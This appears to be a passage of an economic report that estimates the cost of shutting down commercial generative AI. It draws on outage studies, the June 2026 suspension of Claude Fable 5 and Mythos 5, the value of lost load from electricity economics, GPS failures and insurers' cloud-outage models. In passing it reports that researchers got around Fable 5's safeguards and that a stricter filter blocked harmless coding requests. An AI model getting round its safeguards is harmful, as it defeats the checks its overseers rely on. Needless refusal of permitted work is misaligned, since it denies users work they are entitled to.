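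These studies are therefore evidence that investors relied on ChatGPT within the hour, but an analyst shouldn't count a 6% drop in trades as a 6% drop in output. If some investors switched to Gemini or Claude, the figures also understate how much they relied on AI in general.

Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (2026) use a design closer to scenario B, the loss of all commercial generative AI. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they collected outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025, put those that hit several providers in a separate category, and compared how share prices reacted to company news with and without an outage. Separating the outages can show how much a second provider helps, because a user who has lost ChatGPT can turn to Claude only if Claude is still running. But the study again measures market prices rather than an amount of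 work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Scenario A, in which one provider loses its newest models, is based on the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which began three days after their release. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was given to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the US, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

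In February 2026, President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). This was closer to a forced change of supplier than to a shutdown, because the agencies could still buy other companies' best models.

The loudest complaints in June came from the security industry. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that the ban had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the ban would cut short a period in which companies were using Mythos to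 look for vulnerabilities and test their defences.

These complaints are weak evidence of how large the loss was, since the people who signed the letter wanted the ban lifted. They do point to a harm that output figures miss, because a security flaw that nobody finds in June may cause no damage until much later. It is also unclear how good the fallback was. Anthropic reported that its older model Opus 4.8 and two rival models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, but it also describes Mythos 5 as better at such work than any other model.

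The effects continued after the models returned on 1 July. Until 7 July, subscribers could use Fable 5 for at most half of their weekly allowance, and after that they needed usage credits. Anthropic had also added a stricter safety filter, which blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, advised companies not to expect a simple return to business as usual. If a government ends a shutdown by requiring new safeguards, an estimate that stops on the day the models return will miss part of the cost.

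*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured how the suspension affected programmers. The study uses pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone with permission can merge, or accept into the project. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model that helped, which let Hua identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and had no recorded use of Fable 5.

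The developers switched models almost at once, mostly to Opus 4.8. The share of their pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8 during the suspension. Opus 4.8 scores lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software (69.2% compared with 80.0%), but the developers' work hardly changed. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers also opened slightly more pull requests per day during the suspension than before Fable 5 came out (5.0 compared with 4.8), although Hua had no reliable comparison group for that count.

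These developers normally merged about 92% of their pull requests within a week, so even a fall of 4.3 points would reduce the number merged in that time by less than 5%. That figure includes pull requests for which they would not have used Fable 5 anyway. For a pull request that did use it, Hua estimates a benefit of 2.7 points and cannot rule out one as large as 8 points.

The study is limited as evidence about dependence because users had the model for only three days, too little time to forget how to work without it or to rebuild a business around it. They also had an excellent fallback in Opus 4.8, which had been the company's leading public model until that week. Hua found no increase in merge rates after five other model upgrades in 2026 either, which supports the idea that the difference between one model and the next matters little for most coding tasks. However, in those cases developers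 gained a model, and losing one after months of use could be more disruptive.

The merge rate is a crude measure. Hua checked 2,019 pull requests and found that the developer who opened the pull request had also merged it in 95% of cases, and that nobody else had approved it in 90%. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied with the work, but not that the code was good or how long it took. The merge rate would not reflect any extra evenings that developers spent correcting Opus 4.8's mistakes.

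The data also cover only a small part of the developers' work. About 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Among the 297 developers, the share of pull requests that mentioned Claude at all fell from 16.5% in Fable 5's first three days to 6.7% during the suspension. Pull requests that don't mention Claude may include work done by hand or with another company's agent. Hua repeated the analysis with all of the developers' pull requests and again found no clear effect, but Fable 5 had contributed to so few of them that an effect would be hard to detect.

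### Four days without language models

A small diary study gives a better idea of the effort that output counts don't measure. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to avoid language models for four working days. Participants wrote at least five diary entries a day and gave an interview afterwards. Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

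Some participants put tasks off until the study ended, some abandoned them, and others finished their work to a lower standard. One, who normally had ChatGPT correct English emails to a professor, decided the English didn't have to be perfect. Several underestimated how long tasks would take, and an English teacher had to rearrange schedules or work overtime. Many were reluctant to ask other people for help, though two who did found it more useful than a language model. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

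A count of pull requests or settled claims would miss the overtime and the poorer work, because the number of finished tasks stays the same.

Ten people are far too few to estimate how common each response is, and Oh and colleagues did not measure output. The participants were also volunteers, and one said they would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. METR had the same difficulty recruiting programmers. The participants knew they would have their AI back after four days, so it made sense to put things off.

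### Applying the results to the three scenarios

Most of the biases in these studies lead them to underestimate the loss from a wider shutdown. In every case, people could still use other AI systems. Italian programmers had Copilot, and Anthropic's customers had Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models. Even when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together on 3 September 2026, many models kept running. The studies therefore measure the loss after people have switched to other AI systems, most of which scenario B would remove.

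Difference-in-differences can also understate the cost of a shutdown. When the Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8, they may have slowed the service for the people already using it. Those people were the comparison group, so the method subtracts any such slowdown from the result. This helps answer Hua's question, whether a stronger model helps the developers who use it, but it leaves out a real loss caused by the shutdown. In a large shutdown, crowding on the remaining services could be severe. Similarly, if French programmers had been waiting for code from Italian colleagues, the Italian ban would have lowered output in both countries and the estimated effect would have been too small.

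The Italian ban and most of the outages also happened when AI did much less. A programmer who lost ChatGPT in 2023 lost a source of advice and short pieces of code. Today the same programmer might lose agents that carry out whole tasks, and may have less recent practice doing them alone.

Other biases make the results too high for the economy as a whole. Programmers use generative AI far more than other workers do, so applying the 6.4% from Italy to every occupation would probably overstate the direct loss. The outage studies measure trading only while ChatGPT was down, so they count a trade delayed by an hour as lost. All the bans and outages came with little or no warning, so they are a good model for an emergency shutdown but overstate the cost of one that a government announces months ahead. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a study of an outage that moved a market than of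 one that changed nothing.

Hua's result is the most direct evidence for scenario A, and it is consistent with no loss of output among programmers. It covers only people who had just started using the models, so an analyst should allow for a larger loss if a provider withdrew models that its customers had used for a year. The 6.4% is a reasonable starting point for programmers in scenario B, because ChatGPT had few close substitutes in Italy at the time. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because programmers now use AI for much more of their work. The interruptions provide no comparable figure for lawyers, teachers or office staff, so drills and surveys are the better source for those groups.

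Past interruptions provide very little evidence about scenario C, in which generative AI never comes back. Italy's ban lasted four weeks, and OpenAI was negotiating to end it. Anthropic told its customers on the first day of the suspension that it was working to restore access. Under those conditions, few firms would hire replacements, retrain staff or redesign their work, but these changes would determine the loss in later years. The weekly figures from Italy rise and fall without a clear trend, so they do not show how fast a loss shrinks as people adapt, even in the first month.

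## Pricing lost AI service as electricity economists price blackouts

Bans and outages show how some users react to losing AI, but not what the loss would cost a whole country. To price scenario B, the three-day loss of all commercial generative AI, an analyst needs a value for each unit of lost service. Electricity economists have estimated such values for decades, because grid planners must decide how much to spend on preventing blackouts. They call the figure the value of lost load (VoLL), where "load" means the demand for power, and usually give it per megawatt-hour (MWh). The median Texan home uses one MWh in about four weeks. If a blackout costs a town $2 million and deprives it of 100 MWh, the VoLL is $20,000 per MWh.

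### How economists estimate the value of lost load

The quickest method is to divide output by the electricity used to produce it. A factory that adds $40,000 of value a day and uses 10 MWh has a VoLL of $4,000 per MWh. National statistics supply both numbers, but the method assumes that output stops when the power does and that the factory never makes up the lost production. It also misses spoiled stock and damaged machines. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), which the consultancy wrote for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, notes that the method may understate business losses in the short run. In the long run it may overstate them, because firms learn to use less electricity.

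Surveys take more work. Brattle asked 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses to imagine blackouts of different lengths, at different times, with and without warning. Households said whether they would pay a one-off fee for temporary backup power, and businesses estimated their total costs, including lost operations and ruined materials. But people may not act as they say they would, and few managers have worked out what a blackout would cost them. Only 1.2% of the businesses Brattle approached completed the survey.

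Economists can also look at what people spend on backup. If a firm pays $5,000 a year for a generator that it expects to supply 1 MWh during blackouts, it presumably values that MWh at $5,000 or more. This evidence comes from real decisions, but it is of little use where the power rarely fails, because a firm there may sensibly do without a generator even if a blackout would hurt it badly.

Brattle's survey produced these values for a weekday afternoon blackout without warning, in 2024 dollars per MWh:

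| Customers | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $3,964 | $2,039 | $1,407 | $1,091 |
| Small businesses | $666,907 | $253,454 | $195,591 | $239,280 |
| Medium and large businesses | $22,721 | $8,064 | $6,507 | $9,463 |
| All customers | $35,685 | $13,340 | $10,435 | $13,581 |

The margin of error for the one-hour average runs from about $25,000 to $53,000. For Great Britain, NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* gives £23,271 per MWh.

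These values are many times what customers pay. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the Texan household tariff, a MWh costs $150, so households value the electricity lost in a one-hour blackout at about 26 times its price. People use electricity until one more unit is worth only about what it costs them, but a blackout also takes away the units they value most, such as those that run the fridge and lights. In a business, a blackout idles staff and machines, so losing a few dollars' worth of electricity can delay thousands of dollars of sales. Even the Texas wholesale market's surcharge for scarce power, which depends partly on VoLL, is capped at $5,000 per MWh (American Clean Power, 2024).

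Brattle attributes the figure for small businesses, which looks absurdly high, to how little electricity they use. A blackout costs each of them a moderate sum, but dividing that sum by so little electricity gives a huge number. Utility Dive reports that staff at the Texas regulator wanted to give these businesses less weight and use $30,000 for the whole system, but the commissioners accepted Brattle's higher figure. Operators rarely cut off the big industrial sites that connect directly to the transmission network, and leaving those sites out raises the one-hour average to $61,394. The average therefore depends on which customers lose power, just as the cost of an AI shutdown depends on what is exempt.

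Researchers could also use VoLL to estimate the cost of a blackout caused by an AI system, which would help them rank loss-of-control scenarios by economic impact, as Stix and colleagues do. But this would measure the harm that a shutdown would prevent, not the cost of the shutdown.

### Choosing a unit for AI

The token is the closest match to a megawatt-hour, but token counts are a poor guide to both work and value. Light users would have an enormous value per token, as small Texan businesses do per MWh, because the value is divided by so little usage.

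NERA found a similar distortion in Britain. Customers care more about keeping their power in winter than in summer, but the value per MWh is lower in winter because they use more electricity then. The national figure has barely changed since a 2011 study, which put it at £23,575 per MWh in 2025 prices. People now ask for less compensation for a short power cut, but they use less electricity too, and the two changes roughly cancel out. NERA suggests it may be time to stop quoting VoLL per MWh. Token use changes much faster than electricity use. Among Ramp's business customers, it rose 37% in four weeks this autumn. If the value of their work had stayed the same, the value per token would have fallen by 27%.

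A finished task, such as a settled claim or a merged code change, is closer to what firms want. However, tasks have no standard size, and nobody counts them for a whole country.

The remaining unit, the worker-hour, is the most practical of the three for a national estimate. It is an hour in which someone uses AI for their job. Surveys already estimate the number of these hours, and national accounts show how much output an average hour of work produces. The unit omits private use and any work that agents do unattended. It also counts all hours equally, although a programmer directing several agents probably produces more in an hour than someone polishing emails.

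### Scenario B by the hour

With worker-hours as the unit, the direct loss per day is:

loss = Y × h × l

Y is output per working day, h is the share of work hours in which people use AI, and l is again the loss rate after people have switched to their fallbacks. In round numbers, if the US produces $120 billion a day, people use AI in 5% of work hours, and 30% of the output of those hours is lost, the shutdown would cost $1.8 billion a day, or $5.4 billion over three days. If those hours produced nothing at all, the three-day cost would be $18 billion.

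More recent data raise both Y and h. US output is now about $130 billion per working day. For h, the survey by Bick and colleagues gave a range of 1% to 5% in late 2024, and *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) quotes a newer range of 1% to 7%. In that paper's own survey, AI users said that AI supported about 20% of their work on average, though the median was 10%. If that average held for the 56% of working-age adults who use AI, AI would support about 11% of all work. This is a crude upper estimate, because people may count a task as supported when AI did only a small part of it.

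The table shows the loss over three days for different values of h and l.

| Share of hours with AI (h) | 10% of output lost | 30% lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 5% | $2.0 billion | $5.9 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 7% | $2.7 billion | $8.2 billion | $27.3 billion |
| 11% | $4.3 billion | $12.9 billion | $42.9 billion |

Use has been rising, so 7% is a reasonable choice for h. If l is 30%, the loss is $8.2 billion, or 2.1% of three days' output.

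The time-savings survey offers a rough check. In the first quarter of 2026, AI saved workers an estimated 2.16% of all work hours. If they lost AI and worked no longer than usual, they would finish about 2.1% less work, which also comes to roughly $8 billion over three days. The match is partly luck, since the 30% is a guess, and the estimates of h and of time saved come from the same survey. But it suggests that 30% is not wildly wrong for people who can still do the work without AI.

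A 10% error in any of the three inputs changes the result by 10%, so l, which has the widest range, matters most. It was close to zero for the programmers who lost Claude Fable 5 but had another good model to use, and it is 100% at Kestrel, the imaginary insurer with no claims handlers left. More surveys of AI use would narrow the range of h, but drills without AI would improve the estimate more because they would narrow the much wider range of l.

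Losses could exceed even the last column of the table. That column covers only the hours in which people use AI, but being unable to do ten minutes of document sorting can delay a tax return all day. The calculation also values AI-assisted hours at average output, although programmers and other well-paid staff use AI more than most. If AI-assisted hours are worth 50% more than average, the $8.2 billion becomes $12.3 billion. Losses among customers and suppliers would add to this total.

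### What AI is worth to households

Private use needs a different method because GDP includes little of its value. In a choice experiment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked roughly 1,900 US adults who use generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in return for money. Each person saw one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access. The answers measure consumer surplus directly, because anyone who gives up AI also saves the cost of their subscription.

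In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, but the number of users had grown.

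Collis had earlier estimated the 2024 surplus at $97 billion by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month. The 2025 total uses the same $98, so the increase reflects only a larger number of users and is not evidence that people valued AI more.

People's values vary widely around these averages. In March 2026 the median user wanted only $11.48 to go without AI for a month. In the data behind the 2024 estimate, 44% of users would have given it up for $1, while 12% would have refused $400. In the 2026 survey, 12% refused the top offer of $500. The calculation caps each person's value at $500, so the true average may be higher. Frequent users valued AI by far the most, which suggests that a shutdown would hurt a minority of households badly and most very little.

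Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up, so the answers might be unreliable, though not necessarily too high. In experiments on other free online services, Brynjolfsson (2025) found that people often valued a service more when they might really lose it.

A more serious problem for a shutdown estimate is that each person imagined losing AI while everybody else kept it. A student might want a lot of money to give up ChatGPT if it meant falling behind classmates who still had it, but much less if the whole class lost it. But someone who planned to ask a friend with access might want more money in a shutdown, because the friend would have lost access too. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

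At $183 billion a year, three days of lost surplus come to $1.5 billion. That is probably too high for scenario B, because people can put off many private questions for three days but not for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly note that people may want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give up AI for a year. Adding the whole $1.5 billion to the $8.2 billion of lost output would also probably count some losses twice, because nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work.

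### What spending on AI reveals

Revenue is easier to observe than consumer surplus, and it is usually a lower bound on the value users receive. Someone who pays $20 a month presumably gets at least $20 of benefit, and free users benefit without adding revenue. According to an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Americans got about $97 billion of surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion from it in the US. The surplus excludes what users paid, so the total value was about $104 billion, and the companies received around 7% of it.

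The gap is probably large for businesses too. Suppose an hour of work with AI produces $100 of output, and losing AI would cut that by 30%. AI then adds $30 of output per hour. The median firm that pays for AI spends $15.70 per employee per month, so half an hour of use per employee each month would nearly cover the cost.

Some firms are exceptions because they pay for subscriptions that nobody opens, or are still experimenting and may get less than they pay for. The floor applies to the value of having any AI at all, which users lose in scenarios B and C. In scenario A, a customer who pays $20 a month for one model and can switch to an equally good one loses almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who use one tool and people who use several. They suggest that the average user may find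 it easy to substitute one tool for another. The cost of scenario A to households is therefore likely to be very small.

Spending on backup could in principle provide another estimate, as it does for electricity. Suppose Harbour, the imaginary insurer that kept its claims handlers, pays $200,000 a year to keep them in practice and expects to lose AI for two days a year. The handlers would settle 500 extra claims on each of those days, so Harbour must value settling each one at $200 or more. Real firms' motives are rarely this clear. Many buy from two AI vendors for different jobs, so counting the second contract as insurance would overstate how much they would pay to avoid an outage.

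### Satellite navigation as a precedent

Satellite navigation has more in common with AI than electricity does. Most users pay nothing for it, it spread into many industries within a few years, and it replaced skills and equipment that people then gave up. Economists in the US and the UK have estimated the cost of losing it.

O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, estimated that a 30-day GPS failure would cost the US private sector about $30 billion (range $16 billion to $35 billion), or $1 billion a day. A failure during the planting season would add $15 billion, because many farmers steer their machinery by GPS. The researchers, at RTI International, worked industry by industry, interviewing nearly 200 experts and estimating extra costs, lost revenue or what users would pay to avoid the loss. They assumed that other countries'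 satellites would fail too, and that each industry would have only the backup it already owned.

They also estimated how much GPS had benefited each industry since the 1980s, compared with a world in which older technology had continued to develop. The difference between the two sets of figures matters for AI.

| Industry | Benefit from GPS, 1984 to 2017 | Loss from a 30-day failure |
|---|---|---|
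| Telecommunications | $686 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Managing vehicle fleets | $325 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Location services on phones | $216 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Surveying | $48 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Shipping, ports, fishing and boating | Negligible | $10.4 billion |

Ships had gained almost nothing from GPS, because a network of radio beacons called Loran already met their navigation needs well enough. But the US switched Loran off once GPS was available, so a GPS failure would now cost the maritime sector more than any other sector in the table. Using the historical benefit of GPS to estimate the cost of losing it would have put the maritime loss near zero. Pricing an AI shutdown at the measured productivity gain could understate the loss in the same way.

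Estimates can also overstate the loss, because some benefits outlast the technology. Fleet managers had used GPS to train drivers to brake gently and switch off idling engines, and most of the experts who discussed this expected drivers to keep at least some of those habits. O'Connor and colleagues therefore reduced their estimate of the loss slightly. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when customer support workers' AI assistant went down, those who had been using it still did better than workers who had never had it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The experiments with fraction problems found the opposite, especially among people who had mostly asked the AI for answers.

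Flytkjær and Sabri (2023) estimated in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* that the UK would lose £1.42 billion if global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), which include GPS, failed for 24 hours, and £7.64 billion, or £1.09 billion a day, if they failed for seven days. They put the yearly benefit of GNSS at £13.6 billion, or £37 million a day, so a day without it would cost about 30 to 40 times what an average day with it brings. Most of the difference arises because the benefit is measured against a UK that had never adopted satellite navigation, while the loss falls on a UK that has organised ambulances and ports around it. Port operations, where automated cranes would stop, account for £1.3 billion of the seven-day loss.

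Flytkjær and Sabri also compared their estimate with one from 2017. Wider use had added £1,174 million to the loss, but better backups had removed £1,171 million. Drivers, for instance, had moved from built-in navigation units to smartphones, which can also find their position from Wi-Fi and phone masts. Dependence does not have to grow with use if backups improve at the same rate. In finance the expected loss was zero, because exchanges and trading firms have clocks that keep accurate time for more than a week without a satellite signal.

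Even for a familiar technology, the two estimates are far apart relative to the size of each economy. Both are about one billion a day in local currency, but the UK economy is only around a seventh the size of the American one. This is partly because the British figure includes £3.5 billion for emergency services, which the US study left out. Without them, the British loss would still be several times larger relative to the economy. Much of the British loss is also not lost output. According to GeoConnexion, the 2017 study's total of £5.2 billion for five days consisted of £1.7 billion in lost output and £3.5 billion in other lost benefits. Estimates for AI are unlikely to be more precise, because there is less data and the technology is changing faster.

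### Where AI differs from electricity

A firm that loses power usually has no other source unless it has a generator. Most people who lose AI can still do at least some of the work themselves, and in scenario B some can run an open-weight model on their own machines. So l can be 30% for AI, while for electricity it is often close to 100%, or higher if stock spoils. Multiplying AI use by an electricity-style value, as if work stopped, would therefore greatly overstate the loss at most firms today. But the ability to work without AI can disappear within a few decades, as in the maritime example, or sooner if firms let go of the people who know how to do the work.

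Much office work can also wait. If firms made up half of the lost work in the following weeks, the $8.2 billion for scenario B would fall to $4.1 billion plus the cost of the extra hours. Estimates of gross loss, which ignore this recovery, can be badly misleading. Flytkjær and Sabri suggest that jamming satellite signals around the port of Dover for a day could cost up to £334 million, the full value of the goods that pass through daily, but most of those goods would still arrive later. There is little evidence on how much lost work people would make up after an AI shutdown, but programmers in Italy seem to have made up little of theirs after the ChatGPT ban.

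The value of an hour of service also changes with the length of the interruption. Texan households would pay $7.03 to avoid a one-hour blackout but only $43.60 to avoid one of three days. Multiplying the one-hour figure by 72 gives $506, nearly twelve times what they would pay to avoid the three-day blackout. With AI, the same method is more likely to underestimate the loss over the first few days, because office workers can find other work at first but may run out of it by the third day.

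If l is 10% on the first day, 30% on the second and 50% on the third, and h is 7%, the three days together still cost $8.2 billion. But a shutdown that ended after one day would cost $0.9 billion, rather than the $2.7 billion that a constant 30% implies. An analyst who measured l in a one-day drill and multiplied the resulting cost by three would underestimate the cost of scenario B, putting it at $2.7 billion.

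The method is poorly suited to scenario C, in which generative AI never comes back. Extending the loss of 2.1% to a full year gives about $680 billion, but this assumes that nobody hires, retrains or buys other software in twelve months. It also leaves out harms that appear only after a long time. Brattle warns against using its one-day and three-day values directly to plan for long blackouts, because longer blackouts bring different kinds of costs. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts from VoLL and adds separate estimates for the most important harms that VoLL misses. For a long AI shutdown, the additions would have to include the cost of training people for work that AI now does and of maintaining software that AI wrote.

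## Pricing an outage as insurers do

Insurers list companies and work out what each would lose if a supplier it relies on failed, whereas electricity economists put a value on an average unit of service. Insurers do this to check that they could pay all the claims from a single failure. The calculation produces two totals, what the companies lose and what their insurers pay, and people often confuse them.

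### From a list of firms to a loss

In *Cloud Down* (2018), the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide set out the procedure. They began with data on 12.4 million US businesses, including each one's industry, revenue and insurance terms. They looked for each company's cloud provider in public information, such as its internet address records and the technologies named in its job adverts. Where they couldn't identify it, they assumed the average for companies of similar size in the same industry. They then modelled outages of different lengths at each provider, added up its customers' losses and applied the terms of their policies.

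In this invented example of the arithmetic, all the firms have the same insurance policy. The waiting period is the time at the start of an outage for which the insurer pays nothing, and the limit is the most it pays any one firm.

| Step | Assumption | Loss per affected firm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the firms | 10,000 firms | | |
| Find those that rely on the provider | 40%, or 4,000 firms | | |
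| Set the length and severity | 24 hours, with 30% of revenue lost | | |
| Apply the revenue at risk | $50,000 an hour | $360,000 | $1.44 billion |
| Subtract the waiting period | 10 hours | $210,000 | $840 million |
| Apply the policy limit | $150,000 per firm | $150,000 | $600 million |
| Multiply by the probability | 5% a year | | $30 million a year |

The $1.44 billion is the economic loss, and the $840 million is the insured loss before limits.

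The last step, multiplying the cost of an event by its probability, is one that insurers need to set premiums and that Lloyd's also takes when it models disasters for the world economy. *Lloyd's space weather scenario sees $2.4 trillion economic impact* (Delaney, 2025) reports that a severe solar storm would cost $2.4 trillion over five years but that the expected loss is $17 billion, which implies a probability of about 0.7%. An official deciding whether to shut AI down should leave this step out, because multiplying by the chance of an outage would greatly understate the cost of a deliberate shutdown.

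Insurers work hard to find out which provider each firm uses, because a provider's market share can mislead them. Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, had about 4% of its market when it failed in 2016. When researchers drew random samples of 100 companies, only about 20% of the samples had exactly four Dyn customers, and another 20% had six or more. Lloyd's estimated the average loss for one hypothetical set of insured firms at $850 million using each firm's actual provider and $1.1 billion using market shares. But the two approaches agreed for broad industries, so market shares are probably good enough for a national estimate.

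Firm size matters more at the national level. Computer Weekly reports that 11% of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions, or 64% when weighted by revenue. In the example above, all the firms are the same size, so 40% of them have 40% of the revenue.

### Why the insured loss is not the cost to society

If the outage in the example had lasted eight hours, the firms would have lost $480 million and the insurer would have paid nothing. Before limits, the insurer pays 58% of the loss from a 24-hour outage and would pay 86% of the loss from a 72-hour one. Therefore, no fixed multiplier can convert an insured loss into an economic one.

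Real insurers pay a much smaller share because many firms have no cover, others have low limits, and some insured firms don't claim. Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, quotes the broker Ryan Griffin as saying that proving a loss takes so much work that some clients decide it isn't worth it. Most households and public services that lose access to AI have no policy to claim on, so their losses would not appear in an insured total.

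Even the economic loss is only a rough measure of the cost to society. It adds up firms' lost revenue, which can count the same output more than once. If a $70 part goes into a $100 machine, the two sales add $170 to revenue but only $100 to GDP. The total also includes sales that firms make up later or lose to rivals, and it usually leaves out indirect losses.

### Estimates for cloud failures

*Cloud Down* estimated that losing one of the three largest cloud providers would cost US businesses $6.9 billion over three days and $14.7 billion over six. Insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion, about a fifth of the losses. Verisk, AIR's parent company, gives a margin of error of $11 billion to $19 billion for the six-day estimate. These figures describe the 2018 economy and are useful now mainly for their assumptions.

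The most important assumption is how much revenue is at risk. Lloyd's and AIR counted only sales and orders that companies took electronically, using US Census Bureau statistics for each industry. This gave manufacturing the largest loss, up to $8.6 billion, because factories take so many orders from other businesses through computer networks. No statistical office publishes a similar figure for revenue that depends on AI.

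A newer British estimate covers a shorter failure. Parametrix (2026), which insures companies against cloud outages, worked with the non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre and found that losing Amazon's Dublin data centres for 24 hours would cost UK companies £1 billion in revenue. Losing Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia would cost them £650 million. Neither figure includes losses among the companies' own customers.

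Lloyd's has also modelled much larger events. In a 2023 scenario, a cyber attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average across three levels of severity. Carrier Management (2023) reports that $1.1 trillion of that falls on the US, and that cyber insurers worldwide collected only about $9.2 billion in premiums in 2022. The scenario measures lost GDP, while the cloud estimates measure lost revenue at listed firms, so the figures are not directly comparable.

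### What CrowdStrike and Amazon's outage cost

Two real failures offer a check on the models, though neither was an AI shutdown. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the crash disrupted 124 of the 499 largest US companies other than Microsoft and cost them $5.4 billion, an average of $44 million each. Losses per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024).

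The 499 companies had a combined revenue of $17.94 trillion a year, or about $2 billion an hour, so the loss equals roughly two and a half hours of revenue. The incident disrupted a quarter of them and, according to Gorelick (2024), lasted days. Assuming that disrupted companies earned nothing until their systems recovered would have produced a much higher estimate.

Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of the loss, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated that the whole cyber insurance market would pay $400 million to $1.5 billion, CIO Dive reports. Parametrix also warned insurers against using the CrowdStrike outage as their main guide to cloud failures. Hospitals lost heavily because they had CrowdStrike's software on their own machines, but they are less exposed when a cloud provider fails. An AI shutdown would distribute losses differently from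 either, with software companies probably among the hardest hit.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, failed on 20 October 2025 after two automated systems tried to update the same data at once. CyberCube estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, probably near the lower end. That averages about $540 to $8,300 per organisation. The waiting period excluded most of the outage's harm from this estimate.

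According to CyberCube, the outage lasted 15 to 16 hours, and most policies had waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours. A firm with a 12-hour waiting period could therefore claim for at most four hours. The magazine Actuarial Review says the outage lasted up to 12 hours, in which case that firm could claim nothing. A disagreement about when service recovered could thus determine whether the firm could claim anything, though it would change the economic loss much less.

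### Why shared AI models are hard to insure

Insurers have started to apply the same thinking to AI but have not yet published a loss estimate comparable to those for the cloud. In 2026 CyberCube published *Machine State of Mind*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, which sorts AI losses into six families. One covers failures in the supply of AI, including outages and the withdrawal of a model. Its example is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, on which scenario A is based.

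Laux and colleagues explain that the cloud procedure doesn't carry over easily to AI because an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for. Insurers would need to know how widely the company has deployed Claude, which of the company's systems it can reach, and whether it helps staff or replaces them. They could ask in a questionnaire, but the answers soon go out of date. Whether AI has replaced staff is probably the most useful of these questions for estimating dependence.

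The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for underwriters at Lloyd's, surveyed its members in mid-2025. They rated an AI malfunction that causes downtime as plausible (3.42 out of 5) but the likely loss as minor (2.87 out of 5). Over a third thought a loss might reach about 15% of a typical policy limit, and a quarter thought it might reach the full limit. This evidence is thin because the whole survey drew 144 responses and no scenario in the summary had more than 19. The members also judged the loss on a single policy, so their ratings are a poor guide to the total loss if thousands of policyholders claimed at once.

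That possibility worries reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a white paper in which Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argues that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across many industries and countries at once. A hurricane damages one region, so an insurer can limit its exposure by covering buildings elsewhere. This works less well for a flawed model because the firms that use it can be anywhere.

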